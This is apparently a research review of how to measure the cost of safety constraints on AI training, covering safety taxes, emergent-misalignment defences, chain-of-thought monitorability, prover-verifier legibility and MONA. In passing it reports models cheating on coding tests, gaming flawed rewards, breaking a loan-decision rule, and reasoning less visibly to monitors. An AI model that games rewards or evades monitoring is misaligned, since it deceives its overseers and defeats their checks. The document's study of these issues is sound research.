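By 2020, researchers had proposed several improvements to adversarial training. One of the best known, TRADES, had a reported error rate of 43.4% under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Plain adversarial training had an error rate of 51.4% at the end of a run, so TRADES seemed to be 8 points better. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that plain adversarial training reached its lowest error, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. After that, it kept improving on the training images but got worse on new ones.

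When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error also rose, reaching 50.6%, so the published figure had depended on choosing an earlier checkpoint. With the same network and attack, the plain method with early stopping reached 42.3% error, slightly better than the published TRADES figure. The apparent progress had come from comparing TRADES's best checkpoint with the plain method's last.

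Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test images can make its error look lower than it really is. Choosing it with 1,000 images held out from training instead gave an error of 46.9% on a smaller network, only slightly above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint. Of several standard remedies for overfitting that were also tested, only one clearly beat early stopping. It reduced the error to 40.2% but used 500,000 extra images, so the comparison wasn't on equal data.

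A mid-run checkpoint's strength as a baseline depends on whether the quantity being compared keeps improving until the end of the run. In pretraining, the checkpoint is usually a weak baseline because its learning rate hasn't finished falling, but it can be the strongest one available in adversarial training and in reinforcement learning against a flawed reward.

### The tax from safety fine-tuning

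*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes early measurements of the alignment tax from human feedback, which depended heavily on model size. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) greatly reduced the drop in InstructGPT's test scores by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that human-feedback training lowered scores in models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them at 13 and 52 billion. These gains were on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, so the trained models may have scored higher partly because they were better at recognizing the task, rather than because they knew more.

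The alignment tax behaves much like forgetting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger KL penalty partly reduced the tax, but averaging the weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off.

More recent work has concentrated on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned several of them on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They used two versions of the data. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning. These are the results for a model called s1.1-32B:

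| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The tax here is 31 points for DirectRefusal and 7 for SafeChain, measured from the model just before safety training. This is the usual method, as Young notes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), and *SAVeR²* (2026) makes it a formal definition:

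change in reasoning = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

J is the reasoning score, θ₀ the model before safety training and θ the model after it. If J(θ) is lower than J(θ₀), the difference is the safety tax. *SAVeR²* says that this difference attributes the loss directly to safety alignment, but that is true only if the same amount of training on harmless data would have left the score unchanged.

Some of Huang and colleagues' own results suggest that it wouldn't have. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. Five passes over short, identical reasoning could easily teach a model to stop thinking early, whatever the questions were about. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on graduate science questions after SafeChain training, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model became no safer, so it is odd to describe the loss as a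 tradeoff for safety.

A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on the same science questions. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text does less damage. Later methods build on similar ideas. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety reasoning instead of copying a larger model's, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also changes how the data is constructed to try to reduce the tax. If the tax falls when the same refusals come from a different source, much of it was due to how they were written rather than to learning to refuse.

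Young's theory offers another reason to doubt that a large tax is inevitable. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal values, and limits how far alignment can move those values to a budget B. If τ is the share of the safety direction (in squared length) that lies among the capability directions, the most safety a developer can gain with no loss of capability is

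B·√(1 − τ)

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured the overlap between a reasoning direction and a safety direction in two Qwen models and found an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude. Squaring this gives a τ of about 0.017, so 99% of the possible safety gain could be achieved without any loss of reasoning. This calculation is rough, because the two papers define their directions differently and the theory assumes small, linear changes, but it is hard to reconcile with a necessary loss of 31 points.

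### What neutral training does

A researcher can isolate the effect of the safety content by giving the baseline equal further training on neutral data. For *Safety Tax*, that might be 1,000 harmless questions with reasoning of the same length and style, also repeated five times. A study by Zhu and colleagues, though designed for another purpose, shows that neutral training can itself weaken reasoning. They fine-tuned several models on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning about maths, code and other problems. One small model, Ministral 3 3B, became substantially worse at reasoning, and Gemma 3 4B did worse on competition maths.

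Training on neutral data can also weaken safety. The harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Other models tested, including a larger Qwen, didn't show this combination of weaker safety and intact reasoning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses. A single neutral dataset is therefore not enough for a firm conclusion.

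An invented example shows how the choice of baseline changes both sides of the account:

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 60% | 40% |
| Further trained on neutral data | 55% | 48% |
| Further trained on safety data | 53% | 10% |

Safety training lowers reasoning by 7 points and harmful answers by 30 points compared with the untouched model. The drops are 2 and 38 points when the baseline is the neutrally trained model. A developer deciding whether to add a safety stage to a finished model needs the comparison with the untouched model, because they don't plan to train on the neutral data. A researcher studying whether safety and reasoning conflict needs the comparison with the neutrally trained model.

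The comparison changes again when the developer would otherwise have used the compute for something valuable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as honesty and caution. The baseline used the same compute and only the usual data, so it included the training that the constraint displaced. The constrained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests built independently of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and its losses on 3.

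In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test where the model can complete the coding task only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The baseline was trained for equally long, so these gains are unlikely to come from the model having learned less. The design can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of how they were scored. That would require a baseline trained on the same health conversations with an ordinary reward for helpful answers.

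### Defences against unwanted generalization

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the models to learn each customer's task without this side effect. The simplest defences limit how much the model can change, so they may reduce emergent misalignment only by making the model learn less. This learned-less confound is a serious concern, because a defence that prevented all learning would also prevent emergent misalignment.

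LoRA limits how much a model changes by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to each weight matrix. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on programming and maths. In its usual settings, LoRA learned substantially less of the new subject but preserved more of the model's other abilities. If a model trained with LoRA is less misaligned than an ordinarily fine-tuned one after the same number of steps, it may simply have learned less from the bad examples. The fairer comparison is with an ordinary fine-tuning run stopped when it is as good as the LoRA model at the intended task.

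Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty and several other defences in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), and measured their effects on both harmful and harmless tasks. Both measurements are necessary because a KL penalty restrains every change from the original model, including the changes the customer is paying for. For example, the penalty lowered the maths accuracy of Ackermann and colleagues' smallest model by 8 points.

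Some protection remains even when methods perform equally well on the new task. *RL's Razor* found that, at comparable new-task performance, reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The advantage came from the answers the model learned to give, not from the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning could do better than reinforcement learning when its target answers were chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point. But these experiments measured lost skills, and a model can keep its skills while becoming misaligned.

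Zhu and colleagues penalise only movement along the safety direction, in the layers where the model seems to decide whether to refuse. They report that this restores safety in both Qwen models while preserving reasoning performance. But ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved reasoning. On graduate science questions, the smaller model went from 29.7% to 28.6% and the larger one from 33.3% to 35.7%. In competition maths, the only change larger than the variation between runs was the smaller model's rise from 0.4% to 4.2% on the 2025 problems, or about one more correct answer out of 30. The models before fine-tuning would therefore pass the same test, since they were safer than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones and reasoned about equally well. Showing that the penalty lets a model learn would require a task on which ordinary fine-tuning produces a clear gain.

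#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of restricting the weights. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same answers as before, and removes the instruction before the model is used. Because the instruction already explains the bad behaviour, training is less likely to make it the model's default.

Tan and colleagues showed this in a toy example in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate 2025 paper with the same main title, used instructions such as a request for code that passes only the given tests. They reported that this reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the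 desired skills.

These experiments measure a wanted behaviour along with an unwanted one, which is the right kind of check because a model that had just learned less would show less of both. But a model trained with the same unusual sentence in every prompt might connect everything it learns to that sentence, and so show less of any new behaviour once the sentence is removed. The control for this confound is a baseline trained with an equally long and equally constant instruction unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. If that instruction suppresses the behaviour nearly as well, the request for bad behaviour isn't what suppressed it. "Without a substantial reduction" could also still mean a small one. If the inoculated model is slightly worse at the intended task, the researcher should compare it with an uninoculated checkpoint that is equally good at it.

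### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also teach safe behaviour during pretraining by rewriting harmful documents instead of filtering them out. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used harmful web pages that a larger language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, they inserted a marker into harmful text so that the model could later recognize such text and avoid producing it.

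The models began with safe text only, and the rewritten material entered at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never. These are some of the results on ordinary tests of ability, in per cent:

| When the safety data entered | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| After 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
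| After 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

There is no sign that the safety data lowers test scores, and the model with the most of it has the highest average. Sam and colleagues observe that starting earlier seems to lead to better abilities, but TriviaQA accounts for nearly 1 point of the first model's 1.1-point lead over the last in average score. The differences on the other six tests almost cancel out.

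The safe-text baseline differs from the constrained models in at least three ways. It never trained on the facts in the harmful pages, which may be why it did so badly on general knowledge. It also had none of the pages that the larger model had rewritten, and a small model can learn a lot about any subject from clear explanations written by a better one. Finally, it had no lessons about danger or refusal. Only this last difference involves safety content, and the experiment can't show whether that content helped, did nothing, or did some harm that was hidden by the effects of the other two differences.

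To measure how the safety content affects the model's abilities, a researcher would need a baseline with equally good neutral data. The same larger model could rewrite the same number of harmless web pages, keeping their facts and adding clear explanations of something other than danger. Suppose this baseline averaged 38.5%. The constrained model's 37.2% would then be 1.3 points below the best alternative use of the rewriting, even though it beats the safe-text model. If the neutral baseline also averaged 37.2%, the safety content would have made no difference, and if it averaged less, the safety content would have improved the model's abilities. Another baseline, trained on the original, unfiltered web pages, would show how these results compare with doing no filtering or rewriting.

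The comparison should also account for the compute used in rewriting. The rewriting model has 8 billion parameters, so writing one token takes about 16 billion operations, while training the small model on that token takes about 10 billion. Rewriting therefore more than doubles the compute per training token, even before counting the compute to read the original page. This matters less when the model being trained is larger, and a developer can reuse the rewritten text. The neutral baseline would need the same amount of rewriting, so the extra compute would cancel out in that comparison but not in one with plain web text.

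The safety results also come from unmatched runs, because models that started on safety data later saw less of it in total. With ordinary text generation, the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. These differences could come from the timing of the safety data or from the amount. Training a model that starts at 20% but sees as much safety data in total as one that starts at the beginning would separate the two effects.

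## Constraints from oversight

Some safety constraints are meant to let people, or programs they use, follow what a model is doing. A developer might keep the model's reasoning in readable text, require answers that a weaker checker can verify, or reward only the steps that an overseer approves. Each requirement rules out some ways of doing a task well, including harmless ones that the overseer wouldn't understand. The usual baseline is a model rewarded only for results.

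### The monitorability tax

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) tests how well this works in 24 environments. In one kind, the coding task is impossible, so a model whose program passes the tests must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this. In another, the researchers add a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer.

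They score monitorability by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the product of two rates, which are the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags and the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.25. The more common F1 score would be misleading here because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor that gets 99% of both kinds of case right has an F1 score of 0.99 if half of the cases involve misbehaviour, but only 0.66 if 1% do. A constraint that made misbehaviour rarer would therefore lower the F1 score and make the model seem harder to monitor, even though the product of the two rates would stay at 0.98.

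Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Larger models do more computation for every token they write, so they may need to write down less of their reasoning. To study this, Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long it reasons before answering. They measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition maths (AIME 2025) and programming contests (CodeForces).

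OpenAI found that a developer who plans to run a large model at low reasoning effort can often run a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute the "monitorability tax".

The paper isn't consistent about how close the match in capability is. Its abstract describes the switch as "matching capabilities", while its introduction mentions "a small capability hit". OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also uses both descriptions, but it explains where the loss comes from. If the large model stays at low effort, the small one can reason for long enough to catch up, so the tax is extra compute. If the large model uses the same extra compute to reason for longer, it ends up slightly ahead, and the tax is lost capability.

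In a hypothetical example, the large model has 100 billion parameters and the small one has 10 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

| Model and effort | Tokens per answer | Inference compute (FLOPs) | Pass rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 60% | 0.50 |
| Large, higher effort | 3,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 63% | 0.60 |
| Small, high effort | 30,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 60% | 0.80 |

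Switching to the small model at matched capability triples the inference compute and raises monitorability by 0.30. Switching at matched inference compute lowers the pass rate by 3 points and raises monitorability by only 0.20, because the large model is also easier to monitor when it reasons for longer. A developer who is satisfied with the large model at low effort needs the first comparison, while one who would otherwise spend spare compute on better answers needs the second.

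Neither comparison covers all of a developer's costs. The monitor has to read 30 times as many tokens from the small model as from the large one at low effort, and Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as their monitor, which is fairly expensive to run. Users may also wait longer, which OpenAI leaves out of the comparison. However, the small model takes much less compute to pretrain, which matters if the developer hasn't trained the large one yet.

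The evidence for the trade-off comes from one training run at each size, and the medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. The models also match in capability only on maths, science and coding, the subjects of the reinforcement learning. A smaller model probably knows fewer facts, so it could match the large one on competition maths and still be a worse assistant for a historian.

Asking follow-up questions may provide some of the benefit with less compute. When OpenAI asked its models about their answers and let the monitor read the new reasoning, monitorability improved, especially at low effort. The developer needs the extra compute only when an answer needs a closer look. These results are preliminary, but a large model with follow-up questions would be a better baseline for the small model than a large model alone.

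### Shorter reasoning

Developers also train models to reason more briefly, which saves inference compute but can leave out information a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured this effect in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A language model scored the reasoning's completeness and clarity on a combined scale from 0 to 4. After 200 steps of training for brevity, the average score on GPQA-Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training for monitorability recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

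An alternative to the extra training is to shorten the reasoning less. If monitorability fell in proportion to the tokens saved, giving up 19.8% of the savings this way would recover 19.8% of the lost monitorability. The extra training recovered almost three times as much for the same share of the savings. On AIME, it did slightly worse than the alternative would under the same assumption, giving up 27.5% of the savings to recover 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

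The study also ran a control that rewarded the model only for writing more reasoning. In this experiment, the control was competitive with the monitorability training, so much of the recovery may come from length alone. The control did much worse in the study's other experiments, where the reasoning had become less informative for reasons other than brevity.

### Whether capability makes models harder to monitor

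Equally capable models may not be equally easy to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked capability and monitorability while training two small reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and found a "weak and variable relationship" between the two measures. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, monitorability rose with capability in maths but often fell as capability rose in other subjects. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell as capability rose in maths but rose with capability in programming.

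Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability is "orthogonal to capability". This slightly overstates the evidence, because correlations that change sign could come from several opposing effects. Their results come from checkpoints of small models, so they don't contradict OpenAI's finding about models with very different amounts of pretraining.

Training on maths raised monitorability by an average of 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but by step 800 the models had lost 0.04 of that gain. A short experiment would therefore make the training look better for monitorability than a long one would. The 0.11 gain is probably an overestimate, because it uses the best score from the first 300 steps.

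The study's most successful recipe trained on mixed tasks for 600 steps and then on following instructions for another 600. In the larger model, its best monitorability score was 0.639, against 0.633 for a run that mixed all the data together from the start. But the mixed run had only 800 steps, so this small lead doesn't show which recipe is better. The lead was wider in the smaller model, at 0.566 against 0.500, but the step counts were just as unequal.

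In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked drop midway through one of them. Guan and colleagues found that these changes largely tracked how much reasoning the models wrote. A researcher who compares models at equal capability should therefore report the length of their reasoning too, because it may account for a difference in monitorability.

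Architecture could affect monitorability independently of capability. A model with recurrent depth, for example, runs the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, as does lower pretraining loss.

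OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to write out less of its reasoning than earlier models, and the reason is disputed. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Critics suspect other changes, and TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the company gave up some visibility to gain capability. Comparing Astra with a model trained to the same capability without the suspected changes would separate the two explanations.

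### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

An overseer who can't follow a model's reasoning might still be able to check its answer if the model explains it clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write checkable solutions to grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In a second role, the prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round.

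The baseline was a prover that earned rewards only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The prover trained with a verifier ended up much more accurate than the model before training, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. But it was still less accurate than the baseline, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the prover trained with a verifier and 80% for the baseline.

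Some of the 20 points may come from how the game works rather than from legibility. One model played both roles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this lowered its accuracy in the helpful role towards the end of each round. Accuracy was also higher in later rounds, so more rounds might narrow the gap. But the prover restarts from its original weights each round, so each added round requires another full training run.

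The improvement in legibility needs a control as well. The baseline's solutions became harder to read as it trained, so a baseline stopped at 60% accuracy might be almost as legible as the prover trained with a verifier. If so, the developer could get the same result by stopping the baseline's training early. The time limit also makes long solutions harder to judge, so people given ten minutes might find less difference between the two provers.

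Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. These are their results on grade-school maths:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

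The translator reduces accuracy very little, but the comparison with the ordinary game is uneven. The split system runs two models for every answer, and the solver can work through the problem before the translator writes anything. The single prover had to write its checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer baseline would let the single prover reason first and give it the same total inference compute as the split system.

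They also had no human judges, so it isn't clear how much easier the translated solutions are for people to check. A translation helps an overseer check the answer but doesn't show how the solver reached it, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would still have to read the solver's own reasoning.

### Feedback on the steps or on the answer

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, and process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers for mistakes that an automatic check of the answers would miss.

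A model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were correct got 16.6% wrong, and 12.4% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. A model trained to imitate human solutions got 14.8% wrong, and 4.4% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. The two were about equally capable, so the difference in reasoning is unlikely to be because one model learned less. Uesato and colleagues emphasize a larger contrast, 12.4% against 3.8%, but the model with 3.8% got only 12.9% of the answers wrong, so its capability is a less close match to the first model's.

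The estimates of faulty reasoning are very uncertain. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake. Process supervision also took more human labelling. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on final answers reduced the rate to 5.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore be available without labels for every step.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision also gave better answers on harder maths, which they called a negative alignment tax. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions from a fixed model. With process supervision, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, a much higher share than with outcome supervision.

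The training data for those two reward models differed in size and content, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test on smaller models. They used the same solutions for every reward model and changed only the labels, with a large reward model replacing human labelers. Process supervision performed best with every amount of data, but the size of its lead depended on the baseline. Outcome labels from an automatic answer check did worst, because they reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Outcome labels from the large reward model avoid some of that problem and did noticeably better, and Lightman and colleagues consider them the more relevant baseline.

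Both sides of this test had the same number of solutions. At equal human effort, the result for maths could be different, because checking final answers with a program takes almost no human effort, while the full-scale process data took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Lightman and colleagues argue that the effort would be similar in fields without easily checked answers, since a person judging the outcome would have to look for the first mistake anyway. They didn't use this feedback to train the model that writes the solutions, so the negative tax is a gain in choosing between solutions and doesn't show that a model learns to solve problems faster with process supervision.

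### Observed reward and true performance

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. A model can therefore learn a plan that scores well for reasons its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, remove that credit and replace it with the overseer's opinion of each step:

ordinary training maximizes: reward now + expected later rewards

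MONA maximizes: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be later, and the overseer makes it without seeing how things turn out.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. During ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods had the same supervision, and the result held on average over ten runs of each. MONA therefore seems to slow learning when progress is measured by reward, even though it produced better programs.

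The ordinary model might also have done well if the researchers had stopped training it before it learned to exploit the reward. As with the flawed rewards in the previous section, a developer would need the high-quality tests to know when to stop.

Another experiment shows why a lower score under a constraint shouldn't always be counted as lost capability. A model had to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, which showed that the extra score came from breaking the rule.

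MONA can reduce performance when the reward is accurate. In Go, the developer wants the agent to win, and the reward measures that directly. But one of AlphaGo's most famous moves against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and propose it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate. The loss in performance also depends on how accurate the overseer's approval is. In a toy grid world, agents with less accurate approval had to plan further ahead to perform well, which gives up some of MONA's protection.

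### A safety filter for a drone

In robotics, a program can approve each action. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a safety filter. The filter predicts whether an action will lead the drone to break a limit on its position or speed and, if so, substitutes the closest safe action. The researchers also penalized the drone for needing corrections and started every flight from a safe position.

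The drone needed 40% as many interactions with its environment to reach a total reward of 200 as one trained without these changes. But each training step took about five times as long, so training to that level took roughly twice as long. In a more realistic simulator, which was itself much slower, each step took only about 13% longer. The same reduction in interactions would cut training time there by more than half. On a physical drone, where every interaction takes real time and a mistake can cause a crash, the number of interactions is probably the better measure.

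The 2.5-fold saving also depends on a weak baseline, which had no penalty for breaking the limits. Against the fastest-learning baseline with a penalty, the best saving was 1.8-fold. The ranking of the finished drones depends on whether the filter stays on. With it on, the drone trained with the filter earned an average reward of 214, compared with 200 for the original baseline. With it off, the drone trained with the filter earned 31, compared with 222 for the original baseline.

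## Which comparison answers which question

The right comparison for a language model depends on the decision it will inform, just as the better measure for the drone depends on whether flights or computing time is scarce.

| Who is asking | Comparison to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with a fixed training budget | Matched compute | The chips and the time are already committed, so any overhead leaves less for learning |
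| A developer whose model must reach a given capability | Matched capability, reported as extra compute | The developer will train until the model is good enough, so the constraint changes the bill |
| A regulator asking how risky models of a given ability are | Matched capability, on several skills | At equal compute, a constrained model may look safer only because it is weaker |
| A researcher asking whether a constraint changes what a model learns or only how much | Matched loss on material the model should know | A difference that remains can't come from a gap in general learning |
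| A team short of data or human feedback | Matched steps, counted in tokens or judgements | Each example is scarce, so the team needs to know how much the model learns from it |

Regulators have a particular reason not to rely on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs. Suppose an ordinary model uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and a constrained model needs 1.41 times as much to become equally capable. The constrained model uses 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is over the threshold, so its developer takes on extra obligations even though the model is safer and no more capable.

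### Compute or capability as the default

Most papers put one comparison in the abstract, so it matters which one researchers treat as normal.

The best argument for matched compute is that developers can't easily get more compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expect to spend nearly $700 billion this year, and the industry still isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that the supply of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A developer therefore has to take any extra training compute from its own experiments or its customers. A matched-compute comparison also doesn't require choosing a test, and it gives an answer even when the constrained model never catches up.

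The best argument for matched capability is that customers choose models by what they can do. If a company won't release a model that is noticeably worse than its rivals', a comparison at equal compute measures the safety of a model it would never release. The result of a fixed-budget comparison can also depend on an arbitrary choice of budget. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier twice and got final error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. The two error curves crossed several times, even when they plotted only the best result so far, so the winner depended on when training stopped. Measuring how long each run takes to reach a stated target gives a single answer.

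Both sides can accept the same curves. They disagree about whether developers accept a weaker model or spend more when a constraint slows training. That choice affects the safety benefit as well as the cost. In the earlier example with 100 harmful tasks, the constraint prevents 15 if the developer releases the weaker model, but may prevent only about 7 if the developer trains until the model has caught up.

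Some developers have accepted a weaker product. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more popular, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too. A company might also learn from that experience to spend more next time.

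A developer's response probably depends on the size of the multiple. It may not bother to make up for a constraint that needs 5% more compute, and can't make up for one that needs 1,000 times more. The response also depends on how much the developer can spend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of performance. A constraint that makes training less efficient should let fewer developers reach it. A rich company can pay for the extra compute, but a company that could barely afford that level without the constraint has to settle for less.

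Matched capability seems the better default for constraints in the middle of that range, because budgets can change from one training run to the next. Matched compute is the right choice for a run that is already scheduled, because its budget is fixed.

### Turning a multiple into a delay

A developer can also wait until it has enough compute. If the effective compute available to it grows by a factor of g every year, it has gᵗ times as much after t years. It can afford a constraint that multiplies the compute needed by m once gᵗ = m, so

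delay in months = 12 · ln(m) / ln(g)

The invented example from earlier had a compute ratio of 0.71, and 1/0.71 gives a multiple of 1.41. With g = 4, the delay is 3 months.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate (g = 5), the delay is 2.6 months.

Effective compute also includes software progress, meaning better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying that by the fivefold annual growth in training compute gives g = 50 and a delay of about one month, with a range of 0.7 to 1.8 months across the interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*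 (2026) collects lower estimates, roughly three- to fourfold a year, which would make the delay about six weeks.

| Multiple m | g = 2.5 (growth in chip sales) | g = 5 (frontier training compute) | g = 50 (training compute and software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 19 days | 11 days | 5 days |
| 1.41 | 4.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
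| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 4.3 years | 1.8 years |

The bottom two rows show the range for weight-sparse models. Even for these models the delays are short, because the formula takes the logarithm of the multiple and assumes that rapid growth continues.

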